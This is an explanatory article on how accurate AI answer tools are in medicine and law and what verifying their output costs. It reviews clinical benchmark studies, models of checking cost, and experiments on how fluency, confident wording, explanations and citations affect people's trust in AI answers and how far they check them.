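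In the published version, Google's Gemini got 97.4% of the exam questions right, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The gap was wider on HealthBench, where OpenAI's GPT scored 88.0% and the two clinical tools scored 62.6% and 61.3%.

The exam results deserve little weight. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested fourteen models in November. The strongest beat the human expert score on licensing exam questions by 7.7 points, but models did less well on other medical question sets. Scores are so close to the maximum that the exam can hardly separate good tools from one another. The questions are also public, so a model may have been trained on them. In the published *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer of the first submission to *Nature Medicine* wrote that "fundamental flaws" undermined the validity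 of its conclusions.

The researchers responded by adding 100 questions that physicians had really asked. Three physicians from a panel of twelve graded each response for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which tool had written it. The general models again scored higher. Spichak reports that two outside experts found this the most convincing part of the study, though one, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, expected general models to benefit from their more conversational style. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and impossible to reproduce, since the team had released only examples of the questions. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said they had asked for access to its software to build a competing product, and that it had refused. The senior author, Eric Oermann, stands by the results and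 says the team disclosed its interests as the rules require.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of anonymous answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. The physicians, who covered 30 specialties, judged questions from their own field. For each pair, they chose the better answer or called a tie on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness.

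The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a tool won minus the percentage it lost. OpenEvidence led on all five criteria, by 25 points on accuracy and up to 39 on source quality. Compared with GPT-5.5, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate 45% of the time and less accurate 15% of the time, and saw no real difference in the other 40%. The win difference doesn't measure how often answers are wrong, because both answers in a pair can be wrong or both can be safe.

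The judgements about sources are the weakest part. In the main analysis, the physicians rated source quality from the text of the answers, without seeing the citations. A second group did see the citations, and the results were similar. But the typical physician took about two minutes to compare two answers and give five ratings, so few can have opened the references. Two physicians who rated the same pair of answers on ease of verification agreed little more than chance would predict.

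### The NOHARM benchmark

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured what could happen to the patient if a doctor simply followed the AI's answer, which is closer to what a reviewer needs to know. The latest version of the study covers models from mid-2026. The team built 100 cases in ten specialties from real requests that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists, altering them to protect the patients. They then wrote ten variants of each case by changing details that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

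For each case, the researchers listed the things a doctor might plausibly do, from ordering a blood test to starting a drug, for a total of 4,249 actions. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9 on whether the plan should include it. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less is an error of commission. The researchers called an error severe only when all three raters did. An AI grader then matched each tool's advice to the list, and it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

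One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, with unstable blood pressure and blue skin. She wants to continue treatment, and her next dose is due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling that dose, speaking to her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen a reaction. The second plan is dangerous despite its precautions, and a physician would have to know the guidance on such reactions to recognize this.

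Advice from 20 language models and four clinical retrieval tools could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates, and the differences among the four were too small to be reliable. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

Doing nothing would have carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of the cases, which is worse than every system tested. A doctor who distrusts the answer and sends the patient home with no plan therefore also risks severe harm to the patient.

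The overall score combines precision (*P*), the share of a tool's recommendations that the experts thought appropriate, and recall (*R*), the share of the appropriate actions that the tool recommended. It is their harmonic mean, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low if either one is low. The score weights errors by severity, with 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe, so one severe omission counts as much as 24 mild ones. Nearly every system had lower recall than precision. The tools' recommendations were mostly sound, and the main problem was that they left out appropriate actions.

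The benchmark may overstate omissions. Wu and colleagues found that their AI grader was very strict and often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add routinely. General models also did better when the prompt asked them to be complete, so some of their gaps came from answering briefly. But the rankings barely changed when the researchers repeated the scoring leaving out one category of action at a time, including counselling.

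The cases are also harder than the average question. Each one had puzzled a primary care doctor enough to ask a specialist, so the rates are a poor guide to simpler tasks such as looking up a drug dose. The figures also describe what might happen if a doctor followed the advice exactly, which most doctors don't do. However, the rates may understate the problem in ordinary use, because the team queried the systems mainly through a direct software connection. When people typed a subset of the cases into the ordinary products, the scores were lower wherever both results existed, although the dates of testing differed.

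### Why the medical studies disagree

| | Vishwanath and colleagues, published version | Feng and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Exam questions, HealthBench prompts, and 100 physicians' queries to an institution's ChatGPT service | 620 physicians' queries to OpenEvidence, plus 187 HealthBench questions | 100 cases based on requests to Stanford specialists, with ten variants of each |
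| Graders | Answer key, three AI models, 12 physicians | 149 physicians matched by specialty | AI grader using ratings from 29 physicians |
| Systems | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenEvidence | 20 language models and four clinical tools |
| Who ran it | Researchers led from NYU Langone | University researchers, with OpenEvidence running the survey | Researchers led from Stanford and Harvard |
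| Ahead | General models | OpenEvidence | Clinical tools |

The source of the questions cannot be the only reason the two studies' results differ. Feng and colleagues also tried questions from HealthBench, the collection on which OpenEvidence had scored so poorly for Vishwanath and colleagues, and OpenEvidence still came first, with a smaller accuracy lead of 14 points. The source may still matter, because each kind of tool did best on questions from its own users, who may have learned what it is good at and take their other questions elsewhere.

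Improvement in OpenEvidence is the more likely explanation for the conflicting results. Improvement in the general models can't explain them, because the newer general models are in the study that the general models lost. Vishwanath and colleagues collected OpenEvidence's answers for their preprint in September 2025, nine months before the rival study. In the published version they replaced the general models with newer ones, but both clinical tools have the same exam scores, to the decimal, as in the preprint. This suggests that they kept the old answers, at least for the exam, and so compared the general models of 2026 with the clinical tools of 2025.

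The grading probably matters as much. In the preprint, a single AI model, GPT-4.1, graded the HealthBench responses and gave OpenEvidence 74.3%. In the published version, a panel of three AI models gave it 62.6%. If OpenEvidence's answers were the same, the change in grading lowered its score by 12 points, nearly as much as the 14 that separated it from Claude. AI graders can also be biased. When Feng and colleagues had the general models judge the answers in their study, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own. But the AI judges mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, so AI grading can't explain the whole reversal.

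OpenEvidence had an interest in the result. It drew the questions from its own platform, emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians and paid those who completed it. Of these, 149 (1.2%) did, and about half of them had OpenEvidence accounts. Account holders favoured its answers more than other physicians did, though both groups put it first. In the study's favour, the academic authors have no ties to the company, planned the statistics in advance, analysed the ratings without knowing which tool was which, and released the questions and answers. There are possible conflicts on the other side too. Oermann's disclosures in the preprint include consulting for Google, which makes Gemini. Several of the NOHARM researchers have also consulted for Google, but general models did not win in their study.

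NOHARM is the best guide of the three to safety, because it measures possible harm to patients and no maker of a clinical tool ran it. Its results suggest that by mid-2026 the better clinical tools were at least as safe as general models on difficult consultations. They do not establish that a doctor should always prefer a clinical tool. Adam Rodman, a senior author of NOHARM, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model, which is not what his own benchmark would suggest.

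### From invented sources to missing advice

Fabricated citations now seem to be the rarest kind of error in products that retrieve real documents, although fabricated cases made AI errors notorious in the courts. The best evidence is an audit by Lotan and colleagues, which confirmed no fabrications among 4,979 OpenEvidence citations. If one citation in a thousand had been fake, the audit should have found about five. The result covers only one product, and it doesn't extend to chatbots without a search function. But users of a good retrieval tool will hardly ever find a problem by checking that a reference exists.

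Like that audit, the three medical evaluations did not test whether the references supported the claims. Vishwanath and colleagues graded the content of the answers, Feng and colleagues asked which answer had the better sources, and Wu and colleagues left citations out altogether, so we can't tell from these studies how often a clinical answer cites a real paper that does not support its claim. The legal test did check, and unsupported citations were common. There is no obvious reason clinical tools would avoid them, since the software works in much the same way.

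Magesh and colleagues consider these errors potentially more dangerous than an invented case because they are subtler. A reviewer who searches for an invented case finds nothing and knows there is a problem, whereas a real case has the right names and discusses the right subject. It may even have a favourable mark from the citator, as the case behind the outdated abortion answer did. To catch these errors, the reviewer has to read far enough to learn who won and why.

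Omissions, like the one in the cervical screening answer, are even harder to notice. Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer looks the same as a complete one to someone who trusts the tool. Reading every source carefully may not help, because the answer can be faithful to all of them and still be incomplete.

The weakest systems in NOHARM had the largest share of omissions among their severe errors. Someone with a better tool should therefore expect fewer severe errors, but a larger share of them will be harmful advice. Across all the systems, though, omissions were so common that the success of a check depends largely on catching them. A physician who caught every piece of severely harmful advice but no omissions would catch less than 20% of the severe errors.

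## How much checking does an answer need, and what does it cost?

How much checking an answer deserves depends on how much error the check removes and how long it takes. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of both. The natural unit is a single claim, such as a dose or a statement of what a court held. Ignoring correct claims that the reviewer changes to wrong ones, the share of claims still wrong after checking is *e*(1 − *d*), where *e* is again the tool's error rate and *d* is the detection rate.

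### An example with eight claims

Suppose, for illustration, that an answer makes eight claims, the tool gets 3% of claims wrong, and the reviewer catches 70% of the errors. Each claim then has a 3% chance of being wrong before the check and a 0.9% chance after it. The chance that at least one of the eight is wrong is 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22%, before checking and 1 − 0.991⁸, or about 7%, after. Someone who uses ten such answers a week and checks them all still has about an even chance of relying on at least one error that week.

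The assumed detection rate of 70% may be too high. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, planted errors in the ratings and asked experts to verify them. The experts caught 44% of the errors, from 29% of the smallest to 55% of the largest, and disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. If *d* were 44%, the chance of an error in the eight claims would still be about 13% after the check.

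The calculation also assumes that the claims are independent, so that an error in one doesn't make errors in the others more likely. In practice, errors cluster. If the search returns an outdated statute, every claim that rests on it is wrong. The average number of errors per answer stays the same, but they fall in fewer answers. In the extreme case, where all eight claims are right or wrong together, only 3% of answers contain an error, and those contain eight. A reviewer who spots one mistake may then reread everything and find the rest, but one who doesn't know that the statute has changed may miss all eight.

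Some errors are also harder to catch than others, which limits how much a second reviewer can add. Suppose two-thirds of the errors are easy and reviewers catch 95% of them, while the other third are hard and reviewers catch 20%. The first reviewer still catches 70% of all errors, but nearly nine-tenths of the ones missed are hard. A second reviewer with the same skills would therefore catch only about 28% of the remaining errors.

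Adding reviewers can make checking worse if they decide by majority vote. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and a majority vote of seven judgments missed more, because the vote misses any cell that most of the voters miss.

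### What happens when errors become rare

Suppose the tool improves tenfold, so that *e* is 0.3%, and the reviewer, who now rarely finds an error, catches only 20% of them. Residual error falls from 0.9% to 0.24% per claim, which is much better for patients and clients, but the improvement comes from the tool. The check now removes only 0.06 percentage points of error, down from 2.1. At six minutes per claim, the reviewer needs about 167 hours to catch one error, up from just under five. If the reviewer still caught 70% of errors, it would take about 48 hours.

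The idea that detection falls comes mostly from research on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a tumour in a scan or a weapon in a bag. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) recounts the experiment that made the effect famous, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. A leading explanation is that when targets are rare, people give up the search sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one.

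Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to say that nothing was there, but their ability to tell a target from a harmless object did not change significantly. Professional radiologists and security officers did not differ significantly from novices.

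Few experiments have tested rates as low as 0.3%. The best-known exception used data from a luggage-screening game. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Based on those figures, a detection rate of 20% at an error rate of 0.3% is somewhat pessimistic.

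Checking a citation also differs from scanning an image, because a lawyer with the case open has one definite claim to test. The closest equivalent to ending an image search early is not opening the case at all, which is tempting after fifty correct citations in a row. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger effect when people learned after every image whether they had been right, but a doctor checking an answer seldom gets such feedback. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign that weak results went unpublished. Detection probably falls as errors become rare, but the 20% should not be treated as a measurement.

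### When checking less makes sense

Some of the fall would be sensible. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search with diminishing returns. Below a certain error rate, looking for an error takes more time than it saves. This break-even rate is κ/(*c* − *R*), where κ is the average time needed to find an error when there is one, *c* is the time lost later to an undetected error, and *R* is the time needed to fix an error the reviewer has found. If κ is 5 minutes, *c* is 10 hours and *R* is 10 minutes, the break-even rate is about 0.85% of answers.

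In the model, as long as the tool's error rate is above break-even, a reviewer who knows that rate and minimises total time will let errors through in 0.85% of answers, however good the tool is. The reviewer responds to a better tool by checking less, so the improvement saves time without making the final work more accurate. Accuracy improves only if the tool becomes good enough that checking no longer saves time overall, or if checking takes less time.

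All this depends on knowing the error rate. Lijo tested what happens when reviewers are misinformed about it, using AI reviewers in place of people. They checked AI-drafted briefs containing nine financial figures each, and 30% of the briefs had a wrong figure. Reviewers who knew the true rate let no errors through, while those told it was 3% looked up about seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. In the model, overestimating a tool's reliability by a factor of ten can cost nearly five times as much as underestimating it by the same factor, so a reviewer who has to guess the error rate should lean towards a higher one.

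Measuring a tool's true error rate also takes a lot of checking. To be 95% confident that the rate is below some threshold, an auditor must check roughly three divided by that threshold in cases and find no errors. For a threshold of 0.3% of claims, that means about 1,000 claims, or 100 hours at six minutes each. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a related limit on detecting miscalibration, a mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. No method can detect it in a sample too small to contain about one error on average. A hospital or a large firm can pool its audits to reach such numbers, but a doctor working alone can't.

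### What a check costs in time

Suppose a question would take 60 minutes to research manually. With an AI answer tool, the user spends 5 minutes asking the question and reading the reply, then 6 minutes verifying each of its eight claims. That takes 53 minutes in total and saves 7. These figures are also illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the time per claim. If each claim took 4 minutes to verify, the tool would save 23 minutes, but at 7 minutes per claim it would take a minute longer than manual research. Faster software would hardly help, because even an instant answer would leave 48 minutes of checking.

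Measured times from other kinds of work suggest that six minutes is plausible. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used software to help them check articles based on data. They spent an average of 24.3 minutes and reached a verdict on six claims, or about four minutes per claim. In Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, the lawyer Stephen Embry guesses that checking takes much longer. He imagines an AI answer with 25 citations replacing ten hours of legal research, and thinks checking them could easily take eight hours, or about 19 minutes per citation. At six minutes each, the check would take two and a half hours, and the AI answer would still save most of the research time.

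On longer tasks, checking may take a smaller share of the time. Lijo cites figures from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, in which experts needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt at it. The review took 27% as long as the task, compared with 80% in the example above. Even so, if someone reviews every output, no model can make that work more than 3.7 times faster.

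The time per claim also depends on how the tool presents its evidence. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), people verified facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles. Participants who saw the three most relevant paragraphs worked faster than those who had the whole article, and were about as accurate. Those who saw an explanation written by a language model were also fast, but missed more errors. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), putting the most useful evidence first cut the average reading from 3.85 sentences to 2.48, and the share of claims that people verified successfully rose from 74% to 94%. These tasks were short, though, and a lawyer who reads only the three most relevant paragraphs of a judgment may miss that the court later rejected the argument in them.

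### The verification-value paradox

The best-known argument that checking cancels the benefit of AI comes from *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) by Joshua Yuvaraj, who teaches law at the University of Auckland. He defines the net value of an AI tool as the efficiency gain minus the cost of verification. He argues that language models have no built-in connection to the facts, that users cannot see how the models reach an answer, and that lawyers have strict duties of honesty. He concludes that any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to check, so the net value is often negligible. In a commentary for a general audience, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls this a hypothesis and adds that the more people trust AI, the more its mistakes cost clients.

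The word "correspondingly" is the weak point, because higher stakes make more claims worth checking but do not make each check slower. A ten-page judgment takes as long to read in a small case as in a large one. Once the stakes are high enough that the lawyer checks every claim, raising them further adds little checking time, though it may justify a second reader.

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply on the Canadian legal site Slaw, objects that lawyers have always had to verify their material, including memos by junior colleagues. It adds that Yuvaraj has no data showing that cases found by AI take longer to check than other cases. The objection is reasonable because manual research includes both finding sources and reading them, and reading a source is usually quicker than finding it. If 25 of the 60 minutes in the example were spent searching and the rest reading and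 thinking, a tool that finds the right sources saves up to 25 minutes, even for a lawyer who reads everything as carefully as before.

This holds only if the tool finds the right sources. A reader who commented on the Slaw article points out that it can take a long time to establish that a case does not exist. That matters less for tools that retrieve real documents, since they now rarely invent a source. But the same reader says that lawyers must also check for what the AI left out, which is where Yuvaraj's argument is strongest. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes the task of improving an AI summary of sworn testimony, using nine transcripts that averaged about 3,760 lines. Without special software, a lawyer has to go through the transcript to be sure that the summary left out nothing important, and that is most of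 the work the summary was supposed to save.

The formula also does not count omissions, such as a missing exception, because *e*(1 − *d*) covers only the eight claims. If the reviewer spends 10 minutes looking for omissions, the 7-minute saving becomes a 3-minute loss.

Lawyers mostly report a gain. In the 8am survey, as reported in LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026), 61% of people who personally use generative AI said that they save at least an hour a week, and only 6% reported no productivity benefit. This is evidence against a net value of zero, but not strong evidence, because people judge their own speed badly. In a study by the evaluation group METR, according to Lijo, software developers' estimates of how much AI had sped them up were off by about 40 percentage points. Lawyers who skip the check may also report large time savings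 that shrink if someone later finds a mistake.

AI answers may also have benefits other than saving time. In another study that Lijo cites, physicians with AI took about two minutes longer per case and scored higher on clinical reasoning. An answer that saves no time after a full check can still be worth having if it turns up a diagnosis or a legal case that the user would have missed.

### Where checking matters most

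Thomson Reuters' *From 'trust but verify' to 'do not trust until verified'* tells lawyers to verify AI output before trusting it, but acknowledges that expecting people to verify every assertion by hand is "unrealistic at scale". The company has an interest in saying this because it sells software for verification, but the point is fair. Reviewers have to choose which assertions to check.

The expected harm from an unchecked claim is the chance that it is wrong, times the severity of the harm it would do, times the chance that nobody catches the error in time. A check removes a share *d* of that harm, and is worth doing when the harm it removes outweighs the time it takes. Because the factors multiply, a claim needs little checking if someone is certain to catch any error before it matters, even if the error would otherwise be serious.

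A drug dose needs checking nearly every time. The tool is probably right about a common drug, but a tenfold error can kill. A hospital pharmacist may notice the error, but a patient who takes the tablets at home probably won't. Comparing the dose with the official label takes only a minute or so. Most of these checks will find nothing, and people start to miss errors when they rarely find any, so it helps to make the comparison a fixed step even when the dose looks normal. Doses for children and patients with kidney disease need more care because the standard dose may be wrong for them.

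A background question, such as how a class of drugs works or what a field of law covers, needs only a quick read of the answer in most cases. The answer may well contain a mistake, but nobody acts on it directly, and the more specific research that follows will usually expose it. The exception is a mistake that affects which questions the user asks next. For example, a lawyer who is wrong about which statute applies can spend time carefully researching the wrong one. Any background claim that later becomes a premise of the advice needs its own check at that point.

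A later reader is a safeguard only if they catch an error before it does harm. An opponent and a judge will both read a court filing, but if they find an error, the discovery itself harms the lawyer and often the client. Errors are also more likely in a filing than in an answer about a routine dose, because filings tend to concern disputed law. The lawyer should therefore read every cited authority and search separately for opposing cases, which the opponent has every reason to find.

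The right amount of checking is hardest to judge for an internal memo, because its readers may change. A partial check is reasonable if a partner who knows the field will test the memo before anyone acts on it. But the partner may assume that the junior lawyer has verified it, and six months later somebody may paste a paragraph into a filing. The author can help by marking which claims they have verified.

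The author can also check only the claims that affect the advice. Suppose that only three of the memo's eight claims do, as with the time limit and the outer deadline in the case of the leaking roof. Verifying those three takes 18 minutes, so the tool saves 37 minutes instead of 7. The chance of an error in the memo is about 16%, compared with 7% after a full check, but most of that risk is in claims that do not affect the advice.

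## How does a fluent answer affect the way people check it?

The detection rate also depends on how the answer reads, although the estimates above use a fixed number. An answer can make readers less wary because it is easy to read, sounds certain, goes into detail or has citations. Most real answers have all four features, so researchers need experiments that vary one at a time to tell which of them matter. Nearly all such experiments used members of the public. Most measured how much people trusted or accepted an answer, and only a few recorded whether anyone checked it.

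### Ease of reading

People tend to think a statement is more likely to be true when it is easy to read. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond "Made with AI"* that this habit used to be useful because polished prose took education and editing, so it was some evidence that the writer was competent. A language model produces polished prose with almost no effort, whether or not the content is true.

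AI text seems easier to read than human writing. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of texts and found the human-written one more readable only about 30% of the time. They also tended to assume that a person had written the more readable text.

Zhang and colleagues gave 81 people three short summaries each, on silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, and excluded anyone with expert knowledge of the subjects. Some summaries were accurate, and others were made up but matched the accurate ones in length and tone, such as a history of silk under a fictional Hua Dynasty. On a scale from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual), people who saw plain text rated the made-up summaries 6.28 on average and the accurate ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One participant reported judging accuracy by "how the text was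 worded and flowed".

This is weak evidence about fluency itself. Every summary read well, so the experiment didn't test whether a clumsier fabricated summary would have scored lower. Also, among the plain texts, the fabricated summaries were about silk and matcha, while the accurate one was always about quantum computing, which lay readers may find less believable.

Fluency is hard to isolate because text that is hard to read is usually also hard to understand. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), a pilot study of machine translation, tried to separate the two by picking some translations that read well but got the meaning wrong, and others that read badly. But the clumsy translations were generally also less accurate. The clumsy translation in the survey was so confusing that half of the participants who answered every other comprehension question correctly got the question about it wrong.

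Newer studies have similar problems. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) measured the readability of its medical answers but did not vary it. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that readability did not predict how persuasive an AI's answers were. However, the answers became easier to read whenever the researchers made them warmer or more personal, so the analysis can't separate these effects. Easy reading alone may plausibly make people check an AI answer less, but no study has yet isolated this effect.

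### Confident wording

Readers use phrases like "I am sure" and "possibly" to judge how likely a statement is to be true. That is sensible with a colleague who hedges when unsure, but language models hedge little. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models stated 94% confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) report the best test of wording in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In their second experiment, 179 lay Americans each saw AI answers to 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers prepared nine versions of the explanation for each answer, combining three levels of certainty ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am not sure") with three lengths. People's confidence fell clearly with each drop in stated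 certainty, whichever model had written the explanation.

The evidence here isolates the effect of wording much better than the studies above isolate the effect of ease of reading. In the shortest versions, which gave only the answer and the statement of certainty, only the wording changed. The longer hedged versions often added reasons for doubt, so their content changed along with their wording.

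In the first experiment, another 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations, with no instructions about certainty. Given one right answer and one wrong one, they would have rated the right one higher only about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about reliability that the explanations did not convey. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed, but there is no reason to think that readers have changed as fast.

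Signals of doubt can also make people trust answers too little. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment with 4,927 people representative of American adults, using answers from Google's AI search on topics such as inflation and vaccines. Some participants saw coloured highlights marking where the model was more or less certain. The highlights lowered trust even when some of them marked high certainty, and people who saw them spent less time on the answers. A suspicious reader may dismiss an answer, which takes less effort than checking it, and so reject right answers along with wrong ones.

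### Length and detail

An explanation gives the reader reasons to believe an answer, and reading those reasons can feel like checking it. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the versions without reasoning had about nine. The long versions contained more reasoning as well as more words, so this result doesn't show how much of the added confidence came from length and how much from detail.

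In the multiple-choice part of the study, participants saw the AI's answer before choosing their own, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. When they disagreed with the AI without knowing the subject, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and sources separately. The 308 lay participants each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so most participants could not rely on memory. Adding an explanation raised agreement with Theta from 67% to 78% when it was right and from 78% to 83% when it was wrong.

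Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, 65% of participants wanted to ask one, compared with 28% when the wrong answer included an explanation.

Explanations that make people agree with a tool more often can improve the average result and still make people worse at finding errors. In this experiment, explanations raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones. If the same rates held for a tool that is right nine times in ten, people would end up with the right answer 72% of the time with explanations and 63% without, but they would catch 17% of the tool's errors instead of 22%.

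Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller experiment, reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, most of which were too hard for them to solve. When an explanation argued for the answer, acceptance of right answers rose from 61% to 75%, and acceptance of wrong answers rose from about 53% to 58%. With only 25 people in each group, the increase for wrong answers could be due to chance.

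Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade people without informing them, but their figures are slightly more favorable to explanations. People who saw no explanation had the highest share of wrong answers among those they accepted, at 47%, compared with 44% for people who saw an argument for the answer.

A good argument for a wrong answer can be nearly as persuasive as one for a right answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models tried to persuade participants in conversation and did only marginally better when arguing for the truth. Human persuaders did significantly better when arguing for it, but this difference between humans and models was too uncertain to rely on.

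### The presence of citations

A citation shows that a claim can be checked and suggests that another source supports it. Both can increase trust even if the reader never looks at the source. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested this with 303 lay people, who each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations from a web search on the answer, and others got random ones taken from earlier participants' questions.

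On a scale from 1 to 10, people rated their trust at 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but the estimated increase was only about 0.13 points, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. Relevant citations added about 0.39 points. Both estimates adjust for participants' characteristics.

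Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), even though the study counted hovering over the citation number to see the web address as a check. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. But seeing a random citation did not reduce their trust in the chatbot's next answers.

Li and Aral found a stronger effect. Adding reference links raised trust in AI search answers as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. The two studies may disagree because readers can sometimes see at a glance that a web address taken from someone else's question is wrong, but may have to open a broken or invented link to find out.

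Neither experiment tested unsupported citations. Because these lead to real sources on the right subject, they probably raise no more suspicion than broken links do.

### When people check more

Citations can also make people more careful. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who saw reference links clicked more and spent longer on the answers than those who saw none, though some of the extra clicks may be due to there being more to click on. Ding and colleagues found that 59 of 101 people who saw five citations per answer checked at least one during the session, compared with 24 of 96 who saw one per answer. None of these experiments compared easy-to-open sources with hard-to-open ones, so the value of easy access is an inference.

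The best evidence that sources help comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, whose study used only real, relevant sources. When Theta gave no explanation, adding sources raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%. With sources, people also spent about 30 seconds longer on wrong answers and 11 seconds longer on right ones, which suggests that some people noticed a conflict and worked to resolve it. In comments, 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer because it conflicted with the sources.

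Adding an explanation removed part of this benefit. When a wrong answer came with sources and an explanation, 77% of people accepted it, compared with 68% when it came with sources alone.

When Theta was wrong, most people who opened at least one source still kept the wrong answer. They got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who opened none. People chose whether to open sources, so the difference may partly reflect who chose to do so. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any source.

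People open more sources when someone is watching. In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT and opened sources at a rate of 64%, compared with 26% in the online experiment. The setting and software also differed, but a professional who checks carefully in a supervised trial may well check less in everyday work.

People were also less likely to accept Theta's wrong answers when the explanations contradicted them, though they still accepted 70% of these, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. One contradictory explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers had contradictions, and the researchers had not planted them, so other features of those questions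 may have contributed to the difference.

### Three ways to show the evidence

The comparison by Irons and colleagues, discussed earlier for its findings on speed, shows most clearly how supporting information affects error detection. They showed 162 lay Americans facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about protecting threatened animals. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong but plausible, such as one that placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada.

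The researchers split participants into three groups of 54. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's words, and the third had only a language model's explanation. The researchers had told the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct.

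| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

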